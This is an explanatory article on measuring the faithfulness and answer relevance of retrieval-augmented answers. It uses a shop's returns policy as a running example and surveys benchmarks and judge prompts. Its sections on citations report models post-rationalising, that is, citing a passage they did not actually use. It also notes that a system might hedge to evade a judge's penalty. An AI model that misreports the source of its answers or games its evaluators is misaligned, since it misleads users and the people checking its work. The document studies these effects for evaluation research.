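# Faithfulness and Answer Relevance: Measuring Whether a Generated Answer Is Supported by Its Source and Whether It Answers the Question

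## Answering from documents, and the two questions to ask of an answer

Faithfulness and answer relevance measure the quality of an answer that a language model has written from a set of documents. Faithfulness, which many developers call groundedness, is the degree to which the documents support what the answer states. Answer relevance is the degree to which the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true. There are two measures because a system can add things that aren't in its documents, and it can also write an accurate paragraph about something the user never asked.

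### Finding passages and answering from them

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Es, James and colleagues (2023) name two limits to this in *Ragas*: the model cannot answer questions about events after its training, and it has difficulty memorising facts that its training text rarely mentioned. A shop's returns policy is likely to be either too recent or too rarely mentioned. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds relevant passages and the model answers from them.

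Before anyone asks a question, a developer cuts the documents into short passages. A program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and stores it in a database. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings. When a question arrives, the program turns it into an embedding too and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest. It then puts those passages and the question into a single prompt, and the language model writes a reply. The passages the model is given to answer from are called the context.

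Zilliz's *LLM Evaluation & Observability* (2023), a set of webinar slides on testing such systems, notes that the search step can return irrelevant context or too little context. Either way, the model may still produce a fluent answer. The slides also list settings a developer has to choose, including the size of the passages, how many to fetch, how to measure closeness and which language model to use. Any of these can change the answers, so a developer who adjusts one has to test the system again.

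Now the example. A shop has this returns policy:

> Orders may be returned within 30 days of delivery. Refunds are paid to the original card within 5 working days of the return's arrival. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded.

A customer asks, "Can I get my money back for a jacket I bought in the sale?" A good answer is "No. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded."

When a chatbot lacks the information it needs, it may make up a rule that a customer could easily mistake for the shop's own. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), businesses now have to pay for such inventions, because courts, regulators and insurers hold them responsible.

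The obvious way to grade the shop's system is to compare its answers with correct ones that someone wrote in advance. These reference answers, or "ground truth", are often missing. Customers ask things nobody foresaw, a person has to answer each new question, and a policy change can make the whole collection out of date. Es and colleagues start from the observation that people building these systems usually have no reference answers, and Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* calls them "expensive or impossible to collect" in most cases.

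Having a good answer to compare against isn't enough either. "I'm afraid not, but you're welcome to swap it" is a fine reply to the customer, yet it shares almost no words with the good answer above. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run contests for question-answering systems since 1999, met this problem early. Its guide to the contest data, *Question Answering Collections*, explains that different systems very seldom return the same string of words, and that a program can hardly tell whether a difference matters.

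What a developer always does have is the question, the context and the answer. Two questions need nothing more than these:

- Does the context support each claim in the answer?
- Does the answer address the question?

A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own. The good answer makes two. The first is "No", which means that the customer can't get a refund for the jacket. The policy doesn't mention jackets, but the shop doesn't refund sale items and the jacket was bought in the sale, so the claim follows. This relation is called entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. The second claim, about exchanges and refunds, appears word for word in the policy. The good answer also addresses the customer's question, because the customer wanted a yes or a no and the first word gives one.

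Faithfulness and relevance don't measure whether an answer is true. If the shop began refunding sale items last week and nobody updated the page, the same answer would still be faithful and relevant, but false. Factuality is agreement with the world rather than with the context, and it requires a different kind of check.

People can do the scoring, but they are slow, so many developers now use a judge model, which is a language model prompted or trained to score another model's answers. A judge can make a false pass, accepting a claim or an answer that is bad, or a false alarm, rejecting one that is good. Precision and recall, two measures from the study of search engines, describe how often these errors happen. Precision is the share of selected items that should have been selected, and recall is the share of items that should have been selected that actually were. If a search returns four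 passages, three of them useful, and the shop's site holds six useful passages in all, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/6. For a judge, the selected items are the claims it accepts.

### How the two questions came apart

NIST's contests are part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In the early rounds, a system returned up to five ranked responses to each question. Each response was a short string of text with the identifier of a document meant to support it. In 1999, human assessors marked each response as either correct or incorrect. From 2000, they could also mark it "unsupported", which NIST defined as meaning that the string contained a correct response but a reader could not tell from the document that it was correct.

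NIST now used the verdict to calculate two scores for each system. The "strict" score counted unsupported responses as wrong, and the "lenient" score counted them as right. Each score was the reciprocal of the rank of the system's first correct response: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. A system whose first response was right but unsupported and whose second was right and supported would get 1 on the lenient score and 1/2 on the strict. NIST also supplied patterns of acceptable wording so that a program could mark new responses, but the patterns could not detect unsupported answers because they checked only the wording, not the source. This is a second weakness of reference answers, besides their cost.

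The assessors also judged support separately from truth. Under the rules in NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, they accepted an answer that the document supported even if the document was wrong. Relevance mattered too. Under the rules for the 2001 contest in NIST's *Common Elements among Tasks*, an answer had to be "responsive" to count as correct, and Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, describes tasks that called for "nothing more or less than an answer". But the assessors combined support and relevance in a single judgment of each response. They had a separate label for a response that was right but lacked support, while they marked a supported response to some other question as incorrect.

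Research on automatic summaries gave the two qualities separate scales. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts and five crowd workers rated summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles. They scored four qualities from 1 to 5: coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance. The first two concern the writing. A consistent summary contains only statements that the source entails, and a relevant one includes only the important information. Because a summary has no question to answer, relevance here means relevance to the gist of the article, which is related to answer relevance but not the same.

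The experts' ratings show that a system can be highly consistent with its source but less successful at choosing relevant content. BanditSum, which builds its summaries by copying sentences from the article, had the highest consistency score, 4.99, but ranked only tenth on relevance, with 3.81. A system that copies whole sentences can hardly contradict its source, but it can easily copy the wrong ones. The reference summaries that came with the articles scored only 4.47 on consistency and 3.77 on relevance, partly because many contained links and teasers for other stories.

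But people asked to score qualities separately don't always judge them separately. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar marks on all four qualities, and their scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. In one case they marked a summary down for consistency when its fault was repetition. The experts disagreed among themselves most about relevance and coherence, even after a second round in which they could see each other's scores. Researchers still use these ratings as a benchmark. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), for example, tests judge models against a sample of 700 summaries from the collection.

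The two questions came into use in question answering, in roughly their present form, with GopherCite, a DeepMind system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). GopherCite sent a question to Google Search, read the resulting pages, and produced an answer with a word-for-word quotation as evidence. No existing question set had reference answers in that form, so the researchers asked human raters for two yes-or-no verdicts.

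The first question was whether the answer was "plausible". The instructions used this to mean "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation", rather than likely to be true, and an off-topic or incoherent answer failed. The second question was whether the answer was "supported", which meant that the evidence alone, without outside knowledge, had to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

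Raters gave some answers one verdict without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page containing that statement. Raters marked the answer supported but not plausible, because it repeats the question instead of giving a reason. When asked for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a full date but quoted lines of the poem that contain no date, and raters marked that answer plausible but not supported.

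The best version of GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of a set of short factual questions, compared with 83.5% for human-chosen answers with evidence from Wikipedia. On questions that called for an explanation, it passed both on 67%. About 90% of its answers to the short questions were plausible, since it is easy to stay on topic when the answer is a name or a date, but lack of support brought the joint figure down to 80%. Plausibility was a good deal lower on the explanations.

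The researchers also tried abstention, letting the system decline to answer some questions. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the 30% of short questions on which its answers looked weakest, more than 90% of the remaining answers passed both tests.

GopherCite also gives the clearest early evidence that an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, 59.3% of the answers from one version of the model were supported and plausible, but only 22.2% were true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted an article about the company's slogan.

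In 2023 the idea became a routine tool for developers. According to Snowflake, TruEra, the company behind the open-source testing library TruLens, introduced the "RAG triad" that July. The triad scores groundedness, which is whether the context supports the answer; answer relevance, which is whether the answer addresses the question; and context relevance, which is how closely the retrieved passages bear on the question. TruEra's *What is the RAG Triad?* explains that the first two are kept separate because a system can find the right passages and write a grounded response, yet still fail to address what the user asked.

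Scoring each side also helps locate a fault. If the shop's search step fetches the page on delivery charges when the customer asks about refunds, context relevance drops, and the developer knows to repair the search before changing the language model.

TruLens, which created the triad, goes further in *The RAG Triad*, claiming that an application that does well on all three scores is free of hallucination (invented content) up to the limit of its documents, so that accurate documents guarantee accurate answers. This assumes that the judges never err. When Snowflake tested the triad's groundedness judge, running on OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-4o, against human labels, its precision was 78%, meaning that roughly one in five of the claims it accepted were unsupported according to those labels.

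*Ragas* followed in September 2023 with nearly the same three measures, called faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance. Es and colleagues designed all three to work by prompting a language model, without reference answers, and released the software.

TREC, where the "unsupported" verdict began, now runs a contest for RAG systems that scores separately whether an answer is supported by its sources and whether it answers the question. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 questions, each two or three sentences long, and answers of up to 400 words in which sentences cite their sources. To measure how completely an answer covers the question, assessors or language models list the facts that a good answer must contain, and the score is the fraction of them that the answer fully conveys.

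The other exercise measures support, sentence by sentence. A sentence gets 1 if the first document it cites backs all of it, 0.5 if the document backs part of it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer has three sentences, the first partly supported, the second fully supported and the third with no citation. Precision divides the total by the number of citations, and recall divides it by the number of sentences:

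$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.5$$

The uncited sentence lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. An answer of one sentence with one good citation would score a perfect 1 on both, even if it addressed very little of the question, and only its completeness score would be low.

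## What it means for an answer to be faithful

To measure how faithful an answer is, a reader splits it into claims, decides whether the context supports each one, and combines the verdicts into a score.

Suppose the customer with the sale jacket gets a slightly longer reply: "No. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded. Exchanges are free." This makes three claims. The policy supports the first two, but it contains nothing about what an exchange costs. Es and colleagues score an answer by the share of its claims that the context supports. If $S$ is the set of claims and $V$ is the set of supported ones, then

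$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Other researchers judge the whole answer as either faithful or not. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark in which models write long answers from a document, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The reply about the jacket would therefore score 0.

The share of supported claims is more informative for long answers, because it distinguishes an answer with one unsupported claim in twenty from one that is entirely made up. But it counts every claim equally, and a system can raise it by padding. If the reply also quoted the other two sentences of the policy, and each counted as one claim, the score would rise from 2/3 to 4/5, but the customer would still expect a free exchange. Padding can't improve an all-or-nothing verdict, but any unsupported detail, however trivial, makes the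 whole answer fail, and long answers have more chances to contain one.

Splitting an answer into claims also takes some interpretation, because a reply such as "No" can't be checked without its question. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, deal with this by rewriting each sentence so that it makes sense without the conversation. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old", the claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A sentence can't be checked if nobody can work out what it means, so their annotators first judged whether each output was understandable. They did this before seeing the source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in gaps in the output.

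### When a context supports a claim

For Es and colleagues, the context supports a claim if the claim "can be inferred from the context". This definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many steps the inference may take or what background knowledge the reader may use, so in practice both depend on their judge model.

Rashkin and colleagues define a test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), that an ordinary speaker can apply. The system supplies a source $P$ along with a statement $s$, made at time $t$. The statement is attributable if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$". For example, "According to the policy, this customer can't get a refund for the jacket" sounds right, and "According to the policy, exchanges are free" doesn't. The annotators' instructions were strict, so "late 1904" fails if the source gives only 1904 for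 the opening of the New York subway. Annotators also had to ignore whether the source was trustworthy and whether the response was relevant to the question.

The test seems to work reasonably well when people apply it. Pairs of trained annotators agreed on 88% to 92% of attribution ratings, depending on the task. In one task, some models answered without seeing the source document. Among answers clear enough to rate, annotators found 22% to 25% of those models' answers attributable, compared with 87% to 88% for similarly trained models that had seen the document. But when two of the researchers rated small samples themselves, they were stricter than the annotators. Many of the disagreements were over minor ambiguities, such as a document that refers only to "Mayer" when the answer is about John Mayer.

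A third approach classifies unsupported claims by the kind of failure they represent. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and divided unsupported content, or hallucination, into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the document, while extrinsic ones add material that the document doesn't contain. One article was about the choice of Zac Goldsmith as a candidate for mayor of London. A summary that called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that placed the election in 2016 contained an extrinsic one, because the year was correct but wasn't in the article.

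Later writers often draw the division more sharply. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) defines intrinsic content as content that contradicts the source, and extrinsic content as content that nobody can verify from it. If a document reports an earthquake in 2020, dating it to 2015 is intrinsic and mentioning a flood is extrinsic. This differs slightly from the original distinction, since nothing in the BBC article contradicts the claim that Khan had been mayor, but it is easier to apply. "Sale items can be refunded" contradicts the shop's policy, while "Exchanges are free" adds to it.

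In the 2020 study, added content was much more common than misrepresentation. Four models, now long obsolete, added content in 63% to 72% of their summaries and misrepresented the article in 17% to 20%. Journalists' summaries had added content in 73% of cases, presumably because journalists know things about the story that aren't in the article. Maynez and colleagues noted that researchers had no consensus on whether to tolerate true additions, and argued for accepting them where they improve the summary. This carries a risk, since more than 90% of the models' additions were false.

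Whether a faithful answer must be supported by its source, or merely not contradict it, matters a good deal to a shop, because a measure that looks only for contradictions will pass almost any invented claim. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, saw this with DeepEval, a popular testing library. They had a model answer 250 biomedical questions with and without retrieved passages. The average faithfulness score was about 0.90 with passages and 0.978 without them. Bal and Puhan explain that a model with no context has nothing to contradict, although elsewhere in the paper they define faithfulness as support for every claim. If the measure had required support, answers with no context would have scored 0. *MuninAI* (2026), which tests a research assistant with and without retrieval, instead treats faithfulness as unmeasurable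 when there is no context.

Looking only for contradictions can make sense when an answer is compared with a reference answer, which may be only a few words long and was never meant to contain everything true. The labelling instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), for example, warn that "absent from reference" is not the same as "contradicted by reference", and tell the labeller not to penalise correct extra details. In a RAG system, however, the context is supposed to be the basis for the whole answer, so a claim that is missing from it is unsupported.

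### Truth, citations and use of the source

A faithful answer can be false, for example if the returns page is out of date. *FaithBench* (2024) gives an example of a true answer that is unfaithful. "Water is odorless" is true, but it contradicts a source passage according to which water has a smell. Models can also answer correctly without any documents, as they did for 34% to 41% of the questions in the *MuninAI* tests.

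Jacovi and colleagues' benchmark forbids a model from using outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. This rule is reasonable for a test of reading, or for a shop whose policy page is the authority on its own refunds. It would be less suitable for a medical service whose files contain a misprinted dose. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, avoids having to choose between faithfulness and correctness by giving each claim two labels. In that study, models answered questions about city neighbourhoods from a short brief of local data. One label records whether the claim came from the brief or from the model's training, and the other records whether it is correct. Checking correctness alone would not distinguish correct claims drawn from the brief from those that came from training and happened to be right.

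A faithful answer can still cite the wrong passage. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim. Suppose the search step finds two passages, the returns policy and a page on delivery charges, and the system answers "Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded" with a citation to the delivery page. The claim is faithful to the context as a whole because the returns policy supports it, but the citation is wrong, and a customer who follows it will find nothing about sale items.

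Even a correct citation doesn't show that the model used the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model almost certainly knows the answer already. It may write "Berlin" from memory, look through the passages for one that agrees, and cite that. The result is identical to the answer of a model that read the passage first. They call this post-rationalisation, and they reserve the term "faithful citation" for one that meets three conditions:

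- the cited document is among those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

One test for post-rationalisation used Command R+, a model that Cohere built for RAG, to answer real search questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The model now cited that passage 57% of the time if it had previously judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it, and 12% of the time if the passage was random.

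The 57% has not held up as a general estimate. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they pasted nothing. On the same collection of questions, the model's citations followed the pasted words 14% of the time, and across four collections the rate ranged from 3% to 15%. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. They used a different model and different scoring rules, so their result doesn't refute the earlier figure for Command R+. Neither experiment proves that the answers came from memory, because a model could answer from the Ledger article and then cite the wrong source.

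Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the source of the answer more directly. They replaced a value in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. In the shop example, this would mean changing 30 days to 45 everywhere on the site. A model that still answers 30 instead of 45 is answering from memory. Across six fairly small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. The rate depends on how far the false value is from the true one. For one model, it was 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, perhaps because the model falls back on memory when a date is absurd.

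If the policy supports an answer, it doesn't matter to today's customer where the answer came from. It does matter when the shop changes its policy, because a model that has been answering from memory will go on giving the old rule. Comparing the answer with the context can reveal this only after the change, since memory and policy agree until then. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find out whether it used a source. Anyone who can edit the context can instead change the passages and ask again.

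The same experiment shows how easily people confuse faithfulness with truth. Abbas and colleagues asked three annotators to judge whether answers came from the altered passages or from the model's memory. The majority disagreed with the automatic labels on 20 items. In 18 of these, the answer repeated the false value from the passage, but the majority attributed it to memory. These mistakes are partly understandable, since 15 of the 18 answers also included an objection that the passage looked wrong.

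"Faithful" has a different meaning for chain-of-thought, where it describes written reasoning that matches what the model actually did. For example, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares the reasoning of search models with their searches and answers.

### Groundedness and other names

Most authors use "groundedness" and "faithfulness" to mean the same thing. Es and colleagues say that faithfulness means the answer should be "grounded" in the context, and *MuninAI* uses a faithfulness score to answer a question about grounding.

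Some researchers do distinguish "grounded" from "faithful", but in different ways. Jacovi and colleagues treat faithfulness as a scale and call a response "fully grounded" when it has the highest degree of faithfulness. They also call the subject "factuality with respect to given context", which is confusing if factuality means agreement with the world. Perez uses "grounded" for a claim that comes from the supplied brief, and "faithfulness" for a model's habit of reasoning from the brief instead of overriding it. Wallat and colleagues complain that earlier work used "answer faithfulness" for what they call citation correctness.

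"Faithfulness" can also cover more than support from documents. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, score telephone agents on faithfulness to their instructions, company policies, the results of their software tools and what the caller told them. *HalluScore* (2026) classes an answer that misinterprets the question as a "faithfulness hallucination", so a failure of relevance counts as a failure of faithfulness. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), "hallucination" once meant content with no basis in the input and now often means anything false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls for researchers to agree on their terms. Faithfulness scores from different tools are comparable only if the tools define faithfulness the same way.

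### Hard cases

Even when careful people use the same definition, they will disagree about some answers. A strict reader wants the context itself to establish the claim, while a lenient reader accepts what a sensible person would take from it. The two disagree about each of the following cases.

Researchers differ on whether a faithful answer may include common knowledge that the context leaves out. Suppose a customer asks how long a refund takes, and the system answers, "Within 5 working days of the return's arrival, not counting public holidays." The policy doesn't mention holidays. A strict judge would call the last claim unsupported, while a lenient one would accept it because everyone knows what a working day is. Rashkin and colleagues lean towards strictness. Their annotators failed an answer that correctly dated the musical *Carousel* to 1945, because the passage gave no year. They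 also failed a football summary that put Blackpool at the bottom of the league, although the journalist may have assumed that readers knew. Jacovi and colleagues are more lenient and accept claims that "do not require grounding", but somebody then has to decide which claims those are. The strict verdict seems safer for the shop, because its warehouse may work on public holidays and the system can't tell from the policy.

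It is harder to be strict about inference. Suppose a full-price coat arrived 20 days ago, the customer's return will reach the shop this Monday, and the system promises the refund by the following Monday. That answer takes two steps: the coat is still inside the 30-day limit, so the customer may return it, and five working days counted from Monday end on the next Monday. A very strict reader would fail the answer because no sentence in the policy contains the conclusion, while a lenient one would pass it because the conclusion follows from the policy. As written, all three definitions support the lenient reading. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly allow arithmetic, such as adding the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558. They warn that even this depends on knowing which films make up the trilogy. Maynez and colleagues also exempt anything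 a reader can infer, yet they count "President Obama" as a hallucination where an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, although most readers would make that connection without noticing.

Retrieved passages can conflict. Suppose the search step returns the current policy, which rules out refunds on sale items, and an old help page that offers them. The system answers that sale items can't be refunded. A lenient reader passes this answer because at least one passage, the policy, supports it, but would also pass the opposite answer because the help page supports that. The automatic checker that Abbas and colleagues tested is lenient in this way, since it scores each claim against whichever passage supports it best. A strict reader asks what the context as a whole supports and fails both answers, accepting only one that reports the disagreement or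 gives a reason from the passages for preferring the policy. The result of the "according to" test depends on whether $P$ is one passage or both.

Rashkin and colleagues include the time $t$ in the AIS definition because the meaning of a sentence can depend on when somebody says it. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" follows from a page giving the date of death, November 2001, if someone says it in 2021, but not in 2010. Time also matters when a source may be outdated. Suppose the shop's page is dated two years ago, and the system tells a customer, "You have 30 days." A lenient reader takes the page as the current policy and judges the answer faithful. A strict reader takes the page as showing only what the rule was two years ago, and thinks the system should have given the date. Neither reader is checking whether the rule has changed, which is a matter of factuality. If the page has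 no date, even the strict reader has little basis for a judgment.

The last case is a true quotation that misleads by what it leaves out. The customer asks about a refund for the sale jacket, and the system replies with the policy's exact words, "Orders may be returned within 30 days of delivery." A lenient reader who checks claims one at a time gives the answer a perfect score, but the customer will take it as a yes. A strict reader fails it, because the rules that Rashkin and colleagues gave their annotators class an output that is misleadingly worded or lacks important context as "not fully attributable". Annotators were told to ask themselves whether the source's author would agree with the interpretation, a standard borrowed from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR. Sentences that are each accurate can together suggest something the source doesn't support, which is also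 a reason to judge an answer as a whole.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) argues instead for counting what an answer omits as well as what it gets wrong, because a model can raise its supported share by saying less. On a benchmark built from Formula 1 data, the researchers could list every relevant fact. Among the leading models, the one with the highest supported share covered only 46% of those facts, and counting coverage changed the models' ranking. The shop has no such list, because the parts of its policy that an answer needs to include depend on what the customer asked.

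## What it means for an answer to be relevant

Suppose the customer with the sale jacket asks, "Can I get my money back, and if not, can I exchange it?" A developer who wants a relevant answer might be looking for any of four qualities:

- The answer is on the topic. "Refunds are paid to the original card within 5 working days of the return's arrival" is about refunds, although the customer learns nothing about the jacket from it.
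- The answer addresses the question. "You can't get your money back" supplies some of what the customer wanted to know.
- The answer is complete. "You can't get your money back, but you can exchange it" covers both parts.
- The answer contains nothing unneeded. The complete answer would lose this quality if the system went on to explain how quickly the shop pays refunds.

Published measures combine these in different ways, and some also require the answer to be correct. The choice of measure affects what a developer can learn from a low score.

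### How an answer differs from a remark on the same topic

The difference between being on the topic and addressing the question has a precise form in the theory of meaning. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, treat a question as a division of the possibilities. Suppose a customer has bought a jacket, a coat and a scarf, and asks which of them the shop will refund. The shop will either refund each item or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, from none of the items to all three. A reply answers the question to the extent that it rules some of these out. If $n$ possibilities are open before the reply and $m$ are open after it, then

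$$m = n:\ \text{no answer} \qquad 1 < m < n:\ \text{partial answer} \qquad m = 1 < n:\ \text{complete answer}$$

"Not the jacket" leaves four of the eight possibilities, so it is a partial answer. "The coat and the scarf, but not the jacket" leaves one. The policy's sentence about paying refunds to the original card leaves all eight, so it doesn't answer the question at all, even though it is about refunds.

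The count depends on what the customer already knows. "Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded" is a complete answer for a customer who remembers buying the jacket in the sale, but it leaves both possibilities open for one who has forgotten. Groenendijk and Stokhof make this central to their theory, since people ask questions to fill gaps in their own information. A judge model usually has only the wording of the question, so its judgement rests on an assumption about where the gap is.

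Their definition of relevance doesn't require truth. A reply is relevant if it gives at least a partial answer, and they use a separate condition, called quality, for whether that answer is true. Cross and Roelofsen (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, give two examples for the question of who was President of the United States in 1978. Most theorists accept a full sentence naming Gerald Ford as an answer, though a wrong one, because the President was Jimmy Carter. "Someone over three inches tall" is true, but most theorists don't count it as an answer.

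The theory awkwardly implies that "probably not" does nothing to answer a yes-or-no question, because the question has only two possibilities and the reply rules out neither. Cross and Roelofsen raise a different difficulty with the question "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The reply "Ann isn't coming" makes the question pointless without settling it in the way the questioner intended, and a simple division of possibilities can't represent that. They also point out that theorists don't start from a shared idea of what an answer is, so it isn't surprising that the makers of relevance measures disagree.

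### Saying too little and too much

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that conversation is normally cooperative and that people expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compares this to working together on a practical job. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six, and someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed a good book.

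These expectations explain how an indirect reply can be relevant. A driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by says, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply doesn't mention petrol, but it would be unhelpful if the garage were shut or had no petrol, so the driver concludes that it is probably open and selling some. A judge that compares only the literal content of a reply with the question will miss what the reply implies. If the shop's system answers the refund question with "You can exchange it", most customers will understand that they can't have their money back, because a helpful assistant would have mentioned a refund if one were available.

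People also draw conclusions from what someone leaves out. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the student's English and attendance, and the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. An answer can mislead in this way. *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which a wallet's owner asks the person who has pocketed it whether they know where it is. The thief replies, "I saw it on the kitchen table earlier." Taken literally, this is at most a partial answer, but the owner is likely to understand it as "No, but I saw it on the kitchen table earlier."

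Sometimes the best available answer is incomplete. Suppose a person planning a trip asks where a friend lives, and the reply is "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker gives less detail than the questioner needs because they have no evidence for anything more specific. A RAG system is in the same position when its documents cover only part of a question. If a customer asks whether they can exchange a jacket and who pays the postage, but the policy covers only the exchange, the system can fully answer the postage question only by making something up. A measure that rewards completeness can therefore discourage faithfulness.

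Grice was less sure that saying too much is a fault of the same kind. It might only waste time, although extra details can raise side issues or make the hearer look for a point that isn't there. He also suspected that the maxim of relation already covers saying too much. Groenendijk and Stokhof instead rank answers. If two replies both settle the question, the one that claims less is better. The longer reply still counts as a complete answer on their account, which seems sensible.

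How much extra information an answer should include depends on what the questioner is trying to do. Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, found in two experiments that people answering yes-or-no questions choose what to add according to the questioner's goals. Most of the language models they tested, which are now old, didn't do this and tended to include irrelevant information. In the sale jacket example, "No" would be enough to answer the customer's question about a refund, but the good answer also mentions exchanges because someone who can't return a jacket for money will probably want to know about them.

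### What the published measures include

Es and colleagues leave factual accuracy out of relevance but penalize incomplete or redundant answers. To test their measure, they created the less relevant answers by asking ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner", so the test covered missing information much better than padding or answers to a different question. Their two annotators agreed on relevance in about 90% of cases, compared with about 95% for faithfulness.

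Because relevance doesn't measure accuracy, it is reasonably independent of faithfulness. Suppose the system tells the customer, "Yes, you can get your money back for the jacket." This addresses the question completely and adds nothing else, so it should score well on relevance, but its faithfulness score should be 0. From those two scores, a developer can tell that the answer addresses the question but gets the policy wrong. Adding "Exchanges are free" to an answer can still lower both scores, faithfulness because the claim is unsupported and relevance because the customer didn't ask about exchanges.

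Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) mix the two measures more thoroughly in *ARES*. ARES trains small judge models on artificial examples, and the researchers also wrote prompts for larger models to do the same judging. Their relevance prompt has the judge check that the answer covers every part of the question and "provides only correct information from the document". Their faithfulness prompt already rules out answers that add to the document or contradict it. The false promise of a refund would therefore fail both tests, and the developer couldn't tell from the scores whether the system had misunderstood the customer or the policy.

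The training examples for the small judges have the same problem. For both faithfulness and relevance, Saad-Falcon and colleagues took half of their bad answers from other passages and had a language model write contradictory answers for the other half. A contradictory answer may still address the question, and an answer taken from another passage is likely to be both unfaithful and irrelevant, so neither kind helps a judge learn to distinguish unfaithfulness from irrelevance.

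TruLens, the testing library behind the RAG triad, is inconsistent about whether an answer must be correct to be relevant. Snowflake explains that under TruLens's definition "an incorrect answer can still be scored as perfectly relevant". But on the 0-to-3 scale in the prompt it published, a response that is "confidently FALSE" scores 0, as does "I don't know". The score rises as the response covers more of the question, and the prompt has no explicit penalty for padding.

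The prompt doesn't define "false". If it means false according to the documents, the relevance score includes faithfulness, as in ARES. If it means false in the world, the score includes factuality, and a faithful answer taken from an outdated policy page should get 0. The judge's training data is unlikely to cover a shop's rule change but may well include the capital of Australia, so two equally wrong answers could get different relevance scores. The word "confidently" makes this worse, because a system might avoid the penalty by hedging. Snowflake's test can't measure how often any of this happens, because it made its bad examples by shuffling correct answers among questions and wasn't designed to include answers that address the question but are wrong.

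Other papers define relevance differently, and they disagree on whether it includes completeness. *ragR* (2026), which describes an R package, has human raters give 0.5 to an answer that covers only part of the question, is noticeably indirect, or contains a lot of irrelevant material. The raters judge correctness and faithfulness separately. *Demo* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions on long COVID, separates relevance from comprehensiveness. If someone asks for the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear energy, an answer that gives only the benefits is incomplete, while a digression about nuclear bombs is irrelevant. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) also lists completeness separately and defines answer relevance only as directly addressing the query.

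*Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) includes a French prompt that explicitly excludes truth from the judgment of relevance. The judge examines every sentence and gives 0 to an answer that is only partly relevant and strays from the subject. By contrast, *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), a report on a contest entry, uses a single "relevance" score whose top mark requires a correct answer with no irrelevant content.

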